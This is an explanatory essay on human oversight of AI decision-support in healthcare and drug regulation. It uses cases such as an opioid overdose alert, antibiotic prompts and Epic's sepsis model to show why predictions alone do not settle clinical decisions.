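# Human oversight of AI decision-support in healthcare and pharmaceuticals

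## The tools, the decisions and the argument for human interpretation

Human oversight of AI decision support means people monitoring, interpreting, correcting, overriding or stopping AI systems that inform decisions about patients and medicines. Hospitals use such systems to estimate who will fall ill and to suggest prescriptions. Drug companies and regulators use them to sort reports of side effects and to analyse the evidence for licensing medicines. Regulators, professional bodies and ethicists commonly hold that a person has to interpret these outputs before anyone acts on them. Whether they are right depends partly on which questions a prediction can settle and partly on how well people check the outputs.

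### An alert at the moment of prescribing

In April 2025, 13 primary care clinics of University of Florida Health, in Gainesville, switched on the Overdose Prevention Alert. When a doctor signs an order for an opioid painkiller and a machine-learned model has scored the patient as high-risk, a window interrupts the order and recommends adding naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. Ordering naloxone is the default. The doctor may refuse and pick a reason from a short list: the patient already has naloxone, the patient declined, this is not the right time, or the alert is not relevant. If the patient has had a naloxone order in the past year, the default is not to order it, and the window asks the doctor to confirm that the patient still has the drug.

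The model combines 57 predictors, including past hospital stays, other prescriptions, mental-health conditions and liver disease. Hong, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Protocol for a Single-Arm Pilot Clinical Trial*, expect about 1 in 50 patients with an earlier opioid prescription to trigger the alert. Of those, about 1 in 333 may overdose within three months, compared with 1 in 2,600 at baseline. By these estimates, a doctor interpreting the alert has to consider both that a flagged patient has nearly eight times the baseline risk and that 332 in 333 flagged patients will not overdose in that period.

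Deciding whether to offer naloxone is easier, since it does little harm to someone who turns out not to need it. It is harder to decide whether to prescribe the opioid, at what dose, and what to do about any sedative or depression that may also be in the record. The score doesn't directly help with these decisions, because a patient can score high due to hospital stays and diagnoses that would remain if the doctor cancelled the prescription.

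### AI systems, predictive outputs and decision support

The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) publishes international guidance on drug safety. Its *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The wording closely follows the OECD's definition, as revised in 2023. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds that regulators' definitions converge on a few common sources, which helped harmonise rules across countries but also spread the ambiguities of the originals. As a result, the definition is broad, and CIOMS counts as AI everything from software that experts program by hand to deep neural networks, though it concedes that some organisations define AI more narrowly.

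A predictive output is a probability, score, class or ranking that an AI system produces about something not yet known. Decision support is software that informs or recommends a decision that a person is meant to make. Medicine relies mainly on three kinds of tool for these purposes, and they fail in different ways.

Rule-based alerts apply written conditions. The Florida clinics already had one for naloxone. Its triggers include an average opioid dose of at least 50 morphine milligram equivalents a day (a unit that puts different opioids on one scale), a sedative alongside any opioid, and any order for methadone. A doctor can read the rule and see why the alert appeared. But Hong and colleagues report that preliminary analyses suggested clinicians found these alerts too frequent, inaccurate and of little use. The old alert still runs for patients whom the new model does not flag, because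 the health system wants evidence before retiring it. A Gainesville doctor may therefore see a naloxone prompt triggered by either the rule or the model.

Machine-learned risk scores take their weights from past records instead of a written rule. The INSPIRE trials, four randomised trials in American hospitals, tested one for antibiotics. When a clinician ordered an extended-spectrum antibiotic, which doctors use against resistant bacteria, software estimated the patient's risk of a resistant infection. If the estimate was below 10%, a prompt recommended a standard drug. *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients With Cancer Hospitalized With Infection* (Gohil, Avery and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate model for each organism and type of infection, built on data from 927,008 patients in total. For example, an order for vancomycin in an abdominal infection triggered an estimate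 for methicillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* (MRSA), which vancomycin targets.

Language models generate text. The worked examples in the CIOMS report include models that extract data from side-effect reports and summarise large collections of safety documents. A summary is not a predictive output in the sense above, but a language model does produce predictive outputs when it ranks possible diagnoses or classifies a report as serious. Their characteristic error is a fluent but false sentence, often with no probability attached to show how uncertain it is.

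The distinction between supporting a decision and taking it is partly legal. American law exempts some decision-support software from the medical device rules enforced by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), exempt software must, among other things, inform a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it, and must let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements on software that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it still oversees software as a device if it uses the same inputs to predict a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours. The agency reasons that in time-critical tasks a professional is unlikely to have long enough to review the basis of the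 recommendation. American device law therefore already contains a version of the claim that people must interpret AI outputs, and ties it to conditions that make interpretation possible.

### How to read a score

Five measures recur in arguments about these tools.

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition or event whom the tool flags, such as the share of coming overdoses that the overdose alert catches. Specificity is the share of people without the condition or event whom the tool does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition or event. For the overdose alert, the expected value is the 1 in 333 already mentioned, or 0.3%. When an event is rare, a tool can have fairly high sensitivity and specificity and still be wrong about nearly everyone it flags.

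Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 patients a 10% risk of resistant infection, about ten of them will have one. Calibration is separate from the ability to rank patients, which researchers often report as a C-statistic. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had the event scored higher than one who did not. Random scores would give a C-statistic of about 0.5. Hong and colleagues report a C-statistic above 0.80 for the overdose model, along with good calibration in earlier evaluations.

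A decision threshold is the predicted probability above which one acts, though designers use variants of it. The Florida team set theirs by rank, at the 92.5th percentile of scores in the training sample. The INSPIRE team used an absolute probability and prompted doctors when the predicted risk fell below it. Calibration errors affect these two thresholds differently. If a model halves every predicted risk, the overdose ranking doesn't change, and the same patients trigger the alert. In the antibiotic case, patients with a true risk of nearly 20% now fall under the 10% threshold, and their doctors receive advice to use the narrower drug.

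Neither threshold follows from the data alone. Before a doctor sees either prompt, somebody has already set the threshold by judging how many unnecessary interruptions one prevented overdose is worth, or how much risk of under-treating an infection is tolerable to use fewer powerful antibiotics.

### The decisions along a medicine's life

Prescribing is only one stage at which an AI output can affect a medicine and the people who take it. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) evaluates medicines for the European Union. Its *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) cover AI that generates or analyses evidence in laboratory and animal studies, in clinical trials, in manufacturing and after a drug reaches the market. The table follows a hypothetical new antibiotic from the laboratory to national policy, with one plausible AI output at each stage.

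| Stage | AI output | Decision it feeds | Who answers for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Probability that the compound damages the liver | Whether to give it to the first human volunteers | The company that sponsors the trial and the physician who leads it |
| Authorisation | Predicted outcome for each trial patient on the older treatment, as a comparison | Whether the benefits outweigh the risks | The licensing authority: the FDA in the United States; in the EU, for centrally authorised medicines, the European Commission on EMA's advice |
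| Manufacture | Probability that a batch will fail a purity test | Whether to release the batch | In the EU, a named "Qualified Person"; in the United States, the manufacturer's quality unit |
| Prescribing | Probability that the patient's infection resists standard drugs | Whether to use the new drug or a narrower one | The prescriber |
| Dispensing | Ranking of prescriptions by likelihood of a dosing error | Whether to dispense or to call the prescriber | The pharmacist |
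| Safety monitoring | Classification of a side-effect report as serious or not serious | How soon a medical assessor reads it | In the EU, the company's qualified person for pharmacovigilance (drug-safety monitoring) |
| Public-health policy | Forecast of resistance rates by region | Whether to reserve the drug for hospitals | The ministers or agency officials who issue the policy |

The right-hand column comes from medicines law and professional regulation, most of which predates current AI. The ten EMA principles add little to it. They include oversight in proportion to risk and a well-defined context of use, meaning the role and scope of an AI output, but none specifies who is accountable for a decision.

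The kind of responsibility also differs from row to row. A pharmacist answers for one prescription and may have only a minute to consider it, whereas a licensing authority answers for everyone who will take the drug and can spend months on the file. In safety monitoring, several people share the work. CIOMS lists the steps for a single report as collection, triage, data entry, quality review and medical assessment. If software wrongly marks a report as trivial at triage, the physician at the last step may see it late, and so may be late to notice an early hint of a new side effect (a safety signal).

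A treatment decision can affect people for whom the doctor is not responsible. According to the abstract of the *INSPIRE-ASP Pneumonia Trial*, up to 40% of hospitalised patients receive unnecessary or inappropriately broad antibiotics despite a low risk of resistant infection, and wider use of standard drugs would reduce future resistance. A doctor who orders the broader drug is responsible to the current patient, but not to the people a resistant strain infects years later. Those people's interests affect the decision only if the prompt, hospital policy or conscience leads the doctor to consider them.

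### The argument in four premises

The case for human interpretation is usually made in one breath. It is easier to test in pieces:

1. A predictive output settles a narrower question than the one the decision-maker faces.
2. The decision also needs context, causal knowledge, a judgement about values, and someone who is accountable for the result.
3. People can supply these things.
4. When people review AI outputs in practice, they do supply them.

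If all four hold, people should interpret AI outputs before anyone acts on them. The argument has the same structure whether a person approves each decision, supervises a system that acts on its own, or only decides where an organisation may use the system.

The overdose alert illustrates the first two premises. The model estimates the chance of an overdose within three months. To choose a treatment for a patient in pain, the doctor has to know whether a lower dose would reduce that risk or merely leave the patient suffering, and how the patient weighs the risk against the pain. A more accurate model would improve the estimate, but the doctor would still need to know both of these things.

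The third premise is plausible today but may not remain so. CIOMS allows that some AI-based expert systems could eventually develop refined medical and scientific judgement. If they did, the parts of the premise that concern knowledge would be a much weaker reason to prefer people. Accountability would be less affected, because it comes from law and professional registration, not from accuracy.

Premise four is a claim about behaviour, so it needs its own evidence, and there are reasons to doubt it even before anyone runs an experiment. Reviewers are busy and prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what it failed to flag. In the Florida system, a doctor who marks the alert as not relevant or records that the patient already has naloxone silences it for that patient for a year, whether they considered the decision or clicked in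 a hurry.

A second team is testing whether risk information changes what doctors do. Gellad, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* that better predictions may not lead to clinical action because of workflow, bias and inertia. Their trial randomises primary care practices to usual care, to a passive flag for patients at elevated overdose risk, or to the flag plus prompts that ask doctors to order naloxone or to justify risky prescriptions. To calculate how many patients they needed, they assumed that 12% of high-risk patients would have an active naloxone prescription under usual care, 17.3% with the flag and 20.7% with the flag and prompts. The team expects results by mid-2027, but these assumptions show that it thought only a modest response was realistic. Gellad and colleagues also note that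 several overdose-prediction tools have entered clinical practice with limited validation.

The INSPIRE results are somewhat more encouraging. Among patients with cancer, whose doctors have particular reason to fear under-treatment, Gohil and colleagues found that days of extended-spectrum therapy fell by 17% to 27% across the four infections, with no evidence of more intensive-care transfers or longer stays. Clinicians could override the prompt for any reason, so a recommendation that doctors are free to refuse can change prescribing considerably without visible harm. But the hospitals also gave clinicians education and personal feedback, which makes the prompt's effect hard to isolate. And because the comparison was with routine antibiotic policy, it does not show whether the overrides were wise, or whether the doctors who accepted the prompt had checked it.

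The first three premises can therefore be true while the fourth is false. The decision needs more than the prediction, and a competent person could provide it, but the person reviewing the output does not. A rule that requires human review then adds a person's name to the decision and little else. That failure would not justify letting the software decide alone, since the prediction would still be too narrow for the decision, but it would mean that someone has to find out whether the review works. EMA asks for something close to this when it calls for assessments of the complete system, including the interaction between people and AI. The answer may well differ between a doctor halfway through a prescription and an assessor with months to study a file.

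## Why a prediction does not settle a decision

The case for human interpretation begins with the claim that a prediction answers a narrower question than the one the decision-maker faces. The overdose alert makes that plausible for one tool, but a better model might avoid the problem. A doctor can use a figure such as "12% risk" to decide what to do only if it refers to the right event and the model works in the doctor's own hospital, which may differ from the hospitals that supplied its data. The doctor also needs to know how common the event is, how high a risk justifies treatment, and whether treatment would lower the risk.

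### Predicting the wrong thing

Many American health systems offer extra help to patients with complex needs and rely on commercial software to find them. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used product, which gave each patient a risk score. According to *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, an article from Chicago Booth, patients in the 97th percentile or above qualified automatically, while enrolment for those between the 55th and 96th percentiles depended on input from their doctors.

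The health systems wanted to know who was ill, but the software predicted health-care costs. Cost looked like a good substitute by some measures of predictive accuracy because it is closely related to illness. However, Black patients in the United States have poorer access to care, so the health system spends less on them than on White patients. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to reach the same score. Among patients the software classed as very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

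The researchers then simulated a fairer enrolment. NIHCM's *Research Insights*, a summary from an American health-policy foundation, explains that they replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the cut-off were equally healthy in both groups. Black patients' share of the places rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Even a perfect forecast of spending would not have helped, because it would still have ranked patients by spending. The doctors consulted about the middle band could have corrected some of the scores, but only if they knew that a low score meant low expected cost. Nobody would have asked them about a sick patient whose spending put the patient below the 55th percentile.

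Proxies like this are hard to avoid because medical records contain what somebody billed, ordered or wrote down, and illness leaves only an indirect trace in them. (Databases of side effects have their own version of the problem, since they hold only the harms that someone chose to report.)

### Rare events and false alarms

Suppose the model does predict the right event. Take 10,000 patients, 1% of whom have a condition, and a tool with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The tool flags 90 of the 100 patients with the condition and wrongly flags 495 (5%) of the 9,900 without it. A doctor who checks all 585 flagged patients will find the condition in 90, so the positive predictive value is about 15%.

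Most of the flags are false because the people without the condition outnumber the others by 99 to 1, and a small error rate in a large group produces many errors. In general,

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{prevalence})}$$

The same tool gives very different results as the prevalence changes:

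| Prevalence | True flags per 10,000 | False flags per 10,000 | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | about 500 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |

Even if a vendor reports sensitivity and specificity accurately, a hospital therefore can't tell how likely a flagged patient is to have the condition until it accounts for its own prevalence. The tool is still useful at 1% prevalence, because a flag raises the probability from 1% to 15%, and only ten of the 9,415 unflagged patients have the condition. But a doctor who reads the flag as a diagnosis will be wrong about five times in six.

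Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital record software, provides a model that predicts sepsis, a severe response to infection that damages the organs. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the model's second version at four American health systems. The model ranked patients by risk better at MetroHealth in Cleveland, with a C-statistic of 0.92, than at Oregon Health & Science University in Portland, with 0.85. But when the researchers set each site's cut-off to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 20% of flagged patients in Cleveland had sepsis, against 26% in Portland. This percentage, the positive predictive value, was lower in Cleveland because sepsis was rarer there, at 1.8% of the hospital visits analysed against 6.4%.

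How useful an alert is also depends on the time window. At those cut-offs, staff would have to evaluate between 24 and 69 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis in the next four hours, but only 4 to 8 to find one who develops it at some point in the stay. Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that predictions over the longer window can help with steps such as adding a patient to a watchlist. Those predictions are much weaker support for starting antibiotics at once.

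### How high a risk justifies treatment

A positive predictive value of 15% is high enough to justify a cheap blood test but far too low to justify major surgery. In 1975, the physicians Pauker and Kassirer published a standard method for calculating the minimum probability that justifies an intervention.

Let $p$ be the probability that a patient will have some event if nobody treats them. Let $B$ be the net benefit of treating someone who would have the event, and $H$ the net harm of treating someone who would not. On average, treatment gains $pB$ and costs $(1-p)H$. At the threshold $p^*$ the two are equal:

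$$p^* B = (1 - p^*) H \quad\Rightarrow\quad p^* = \frac{H}{H + B}$$

Above $p^*$ the doctor should treat, and below it they should not. The threshold depends only on the ratio of $B$ to $H$. If the two are equal, it is 50%. If the benefit is nine times the harm, it is 10%, which was the INSPIRE cut-off for recommending a standard antibiotic. That cut-off fits the view that covering a resistant infection is worth nine times the harm of an unneeded broad-spectrum drug, whether or not the INSPIRE team reasoned this way. The overdose alert fires at an average risk of about 1 in 333. Offering naloxone at that risk makes sense to anyone who thinks the benefit to a person who would overdose is more than 332 times the nuisance and expense of an unneeded kit.

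*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) applies this reasoning to rivaroxaban, a drug that prevents blood clots. The patients have had one clot in a leg or lung, have finished at least six months of treatment, and must decide whether to continue. In the trial the paper draws on, 7.1% of patients on placebo had another clot within 6 to 12 months, against 1.3% on the drug, a relative reduction of 81.2%. The drug's added bleeding risk was 4.8%.

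Everyone who takes rivaroxaban runs that bleeding risk, including the people it saves from a clot. If a bleed is as bad as a clot, then, measured in clots, $H$ is 0.048 and $B$ is 0.812 minus 0.048, so the denominator, $H + B$, is 0.812. The threshold is 0.048/0.812, or 5.9%. If a bleed is three-quarters as bad as a clot, which is roughly how most patients see it, the threshold falls to 4.4%.

Two patients with the same predicted risk can need different decisions about the same drug. Suppose each has a 5% risk of another clot, but one thinks a bleed is as bad as a clot and the other thinks it is three-quarters as bad. Among 1,000 people at this risk, 50 would have a clot without treatment. Rivaroxaban would prevent about 41 of those clots and cause 48 bleeds. The first patient should stop the drug because it would cause more bleeds than it prevents clots. The second should continue because,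 by their values, 48 bleeds are equivalent to 36 clots, which is fewer than the 41 prevented. These two patients are fairly close in their views. Some people would accept 22 extra bleeds to avoid one clot, which puts their threshold for treatment at a 0.3% risk, and others would accept no extra bleeding at all.

The arithmetic depends on defining the event carefully. Djulbegovic and colleagues show that if the doctor asks for the probability of *having* clotting disease, and also includes the 7.1% recurrence rate in the benefit, the recurrences are counted twice. The threshold then comes out at 83%, which no guideline recommends, and the formula has no check for the mistake.

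Clinicians can also order a test before deciding whether to treat. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for this choice, one between withholding treatment and testing, and one between testing and treating. Both depend on how reliable and how risky the test is. The same predicted risk may therefore justify a scan in one hospital and immediate treatment in another that has no scanner.

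### Risk under existing care

The threshold formula uses a patient's risk *without* treatment. Most risk models do not estimate this, because their training data come from patients whom doctors had already treated in some way.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a case in which treating a prediction as a decision nearly caused harm. In the mid-1990s, a large project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One method produced rules that people could read, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

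The rule correctly predicts what happens to asthmatic patients under that care, but using it to decide who can safely go home is dangerous because it would take away the care that made the prediction correct.

An ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the problem. Researchers normally check a model on patients held back from training, as Caruana and colleagues did when they reanalysed 14,199 patients from the project. But those patients come from the same hospitals and receive the same intensive care. The asthma rule therefore holds for them too, and including it improves the measured accuracy.

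The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which had a C-statistic of 0.86 on one dataset. Logistic regression, a simpler method with one visible weight for each patient characteristic, had 0.77. The team still chose logistic regression for use with patients. The team knew several ways to correct a neural network for asthma, but could not tell what else the network had learned. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also got aggressive treatment, a network could learn that they were low-risk and recommend sending them home. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the team could see the weight and change it.

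Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model and found the asthma pattern again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and they suspected the same explanation. An expert can delete such a term or redraw it so that, for example, asthma raises the risk. The corrected value then comes from medical knowledge, because the data contain little information about asthmatic patients who were not sent to intensive care.

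A treatment decision needs two estimates for the same patient: the probability of the outcome with treatment and the probability without it. If $Y_1$ is the outcome under treatment, $Y_0$ the outcome without it, and $X$ what the doctor knows about the patient, then the treatment effect is

$$P(Y_1 = 1 \mid X) - P(Y_0 = 1 \mid X)$$

An ordinary risk model estimates a single number, which combines a patient's risk with treatment and their risk without it, weighted by how often doctors treated similar patients in the past. A patient with a high score may therefore benefit greatly from treatment, not benefit at all, or be harmed by it.

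### Accurate predictions that do harm

Once doctors act on a model's predictions, they change the outcomes later used to judge it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model can then harm patients and, because of that harm, appear to perform better.

In their example, a hospital wants to spare people with end-stage cancer the side effects of radiotherapy. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and reserves radiotherapy for patients with the better outlook. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worse outlook, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has stopped giving it to patients who were benefiting.

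A hypothetical example shows how a change in treatment can affect a model's accuracy figures. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. At first, everyone gets radiotherapy, and 60 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group survive six months. The model predicts these rates correctly, and its C-statistic, which measures how well it ranks patients, is 0.60. The hospital then stops treating the fast group. Survival falls to 20 in that group and stays at 60 in the slow group, which still gets radiotherapy. Twenty more patients die within six months, but the C-statistic rises to 0.71, so a manager monitoring it would see an improvement.

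A model that helps patients can also score worse once doctors act on its predictions. If doctors start giving an effective drug to patients the model identifies as being at high risk of a heart attack, those patients have fewer heart attacks, their rate moves closer to that of low-risk patients, and the model's C-statistic falls. A hospital that withdrew the model because of this fall would lose a tool that was helping to prevent heart attacks.

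Calibration does not solve the problem. In the radiotherapy example, the model would at least become miscalibrated, since it predicts 40% survival for the fast group and only 20% survive. But the usual repair is to update the model so that it predicts 20%, which makes the forecast accurate again while the patients still go without radiotherapy. A model that improves care should also go out of calibration. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then either treatment did not change or it changed only for patients on whom it had no effect.

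These proofs assume a single yes-or-no patient characteristic and a past in which doctors treated everybody or nobody. Real care is more mixed. The proofs show that a model can be accurate after deployment without benefiting patients, but not how often harmful prophecies occur. The paper's preferred remedy is a trial that randomly gives some clinicians access to the model and compares outcomes for all patients in both groups. It also criticises the monitoring guidance then available from the FDA and EMA for focusing on predictive performance.

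### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic built it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it was a regression model with static coefficients. Its weights therefore did not adapt to the hospital that installed it. Epic reported C-statistics between 0.76 and 0.83.

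Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019 and found a C-statistic of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%, even though it generated alerts for 18% of all stays. It also added little to what doctors already noticed, identifying only 183 sepsis patients who had not received timely antibiotics. About 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have to evaluate eight flagged patients to find one case.

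The Michigan team tested the model against a different definition of sepsis, as well as in a different place. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis partly from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model was therefore trained to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team's definition was closer to that of the federal health agencies, and the team excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that the two sides differed over what sepsis is and when it starts. So some of the fall from about 0.8 to 0.63 comes from the choice of target, a problem similar to using cost to measure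 illness.

van Amsterdam and colleagues offer another reading of such results, which is that a C-statistic can fall because a model has helped patients. The Michigan accuracy figures cannot exclude this. The change in definition is a more direct explanation, though, and with so few additional cases caught there was little room for a large benefit.

Differences between hospitals also mattered. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that published validations of the first version range from 0.47, which is worse than random, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a further study by researchers in Michigan, Oregon and Washington University. The study found that the model performed worse in centres with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with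 several illnesses, where a good warning would be especially useful.

Epic replaced the model in 2022. The company told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it had adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis, which did not exist when it developed the original. Hospitals can also retrain the new version on their own past patients, as all four health systems in the 2026 study did. Across 227,091 encounters, the new version's C-statistic ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites, and it did better at every site and every threshold.

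Local retraining did not make the scores interchangeable between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a cut-off score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37, so Michigan would have caught fewer cases if it had copied Emory's cut-off. The model also needs a blood count to give reliable scores in the first hour, and 30% of Michigan's patients with sepsis met the definition within that hour without a blood count. The researchers excluded these patients, so the accuracy figures apply only to the rest.

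The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered both a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts a doctor to order them can help create the case it appears to have predicted. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the results, though sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels, which suggests that the effect was small. The study was not designed to show whether fewer patients died. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the new version of the model and that more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

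### Could more computation close the gaps?

An engineer could accept all of this and conclude that medicine needs better software. Models could predict illness instead of cost, use each hospital's own prevalence, and be retrained on local patients when they drift. Randomised trials could supply the data for models that estimate treatment effect, rather than risk, for patients with particular characteristics. The software could also ask each patient how they weigh bleeds against clots and calculate a personal threshold. The combined system would recommend an action and give its expected benefit according to the patient's own values, instead of only making a prediction.

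Much of this objection is right. Obermeyer's team explored alternative prediction targets, Epic's new definition and local training came with a clear improvement, and van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that predict outcomes under each treatment option. Calculating the rivaroxaban threshold takes one line of arithmetic, which software will do more reliably than a tired doctor. The objection is also persuasive because a gap in the software's output does not show that the person reading it can fill the gap.

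The main technical obstacle is a lack of evidence about treatment effects. If hospitals send nearly every asthmatic patient with pneumonia to intensive care, their records contain almost nothing about what would happen to such patients at home, and training a larger model on the same records will not fix that. A trial could supply the answer, but as Caruana and colleagues point out, it is usually unethical to alter or randomise patients' care just to get cleaner data. Researchers can instead estimate the effect by making assumptions about why doctors treated some patients and not others, but the estimate is only as reliable as those assumptions. This obstacle may shrink as trials accumulate. People also lack data about untreated asthmatics, although they know enough about lungs to distrust the pattern.

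More data would not settle what a programme should aim for. Even if the aim is to "predict illness", someone must still choose among different groups of patients: those with the most chronic conditions, those most likely to die, or those who would benefit most from extra help. When Obermeyer's team adjusted enrolment until the marginal Black and White patients were equally healthy, it applied a reasonable standard of fairness, but that standard did not follow from the records. A hospital choosing a definition of sepsis makes a similar judgement about which patients it most wants to catch early.

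Somebody also has to decide whose values go into the threshold. For rivaroxaban the obvious answer is the patient's, since the patient would suffer the clot or the bleed. For a broad-spectrum antibiotic, the patient gains from the extra cover, but much of the harm from future resistance falls on other people. A system can calculate a different threshold for each weighting of their interests. Sinclair, Cook and colleagues, in the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology*, show that once costs enter the calculation, someone also has to put an economic value on preventing the event. Default settings also involve a choice of values. If software is set to treat a bleed as three-quarters as bad as a clot, because most patients think so, it will recommend rivaroxaban to the patient at 5% risk who thinks the two are equally bad, and the advice will be wrong by that patient's own values.

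Finally, someone must decide when the evidence is good enough to switch a system on, and what would be bad enough to switch it off. Patients may miss a real benefit while a hospital waits for a randomised trial, but a hospital that doesn't wait may be running the radiotherapy policy without knowing it. Statistics can describe both risks, but someone must be accountable for the decision to accept one of them on patients' behalf.

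The objection therefore narrows the premise. A prediction alone still does not settle the decision, and a system that goes further can settle it only after people have chosen its aims and weights. But most of those choices do not need a doctor at the moment of prescribing. A hospital committee can pick the target, set the cut-off and require a trial before any patient arrives, and those judgements take effect without anyone reviewing each alert. The argument for case-by-case review is strongest where the deciding fact varies between patients and is missing from the record, such as how much someone who has already had one clot fears a bleed.

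## What human judgement can add to a prediction

"Judgement" covers several things that doctors and pharmacists do with a prediction, such as asking a patient how much they fear a bleed. The case for relying on people is much better for some of these than for others.

### Four meanings of judgement

The simplest thing a person can add to a prediction is knowledge of facts missing from the data. Suppose a patient takes rivaroxaban to prevent clots and buys ibuprofen at a supermarket for a bad knee. The ibuprofen raises the patient's risk of bleeding, but it isn't in the prescription record. A pharmacist can find out about it by asking what else the patient takes.

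Causal and clinical interpretation means working out why something is happening and what would change it. For example, a patient taking ramipril, a blood-pressure drug, might develop a dry cough. Software trained on past prescriptions might suggest an antibiotic, because doctors often prescribe them for coughs. A doctor who knows that ramipril can cause a cough will consider a different blood-pressure drug.

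Sometimes judgement means weighing values with the patient. Lithium reduces the risk of relapse in bipolar disorder but can make the hands tremble. A professional violinist may accept a higher risk of relapse to avoid a tremor that another patient with the same predicted risk would hardly mind.

The last meaning of human judgement is that a person answers for the result. Patients take methotrexate for arthritis once a week, and taking it daily by mistake can kill them. If a prescriber orders it daily, the patient's family can demand an explanation and a professional regulator can stop the prescriber from practising, but they can't hold software answerable in either way.

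Adding facts the model lacks and interpreting causes can make a prediction more accurate, so researchers can test whether people do these things well. Even with a more accurate prediction, the violinist would still have to decide which risk to prefer, and the family would still need someone to question.

### Clinical against statistical prediction

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl published the classic case against expert prediction, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He asked whether a clinician or a formula would be right more often if both had the same information about a person and had to choose among the same few outcomes. Grove and Meehl (1996) explain in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the comparison is about how to combine data. People can still collect the data. For example,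 an interviewer can rate how depressed someone seems, and a formula can use that rating like any other number.

*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes the earliest study Meehl found, from 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess gave prisoners in Illinois a point for each favourable factor on a list of 21, and compared the totals with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists on 1,000 men. When the psychiatrists expected a man to violate parole, the first was right 30% of the time and the second 51%. When they expected him to keep to it, they were right 85% and 80% of the time. Predictions from Burgess's totals were right 51% and 86% of the time. His method did about as well as the better psychiatrist on both kinds of prediction, and it made a prediction for every man, whereas the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

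Later studies mostly agreed. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. Recht reports that the analysis covered 136 predictions, and that the mechanical method was clearly better in 46% of them, the two were close in 48%, and the clinicians were clearly better in under 6%. Recht also reports a second meta-analysis, of 48 predictions, in which 52% favoured the statistical method and 10% the clinician.

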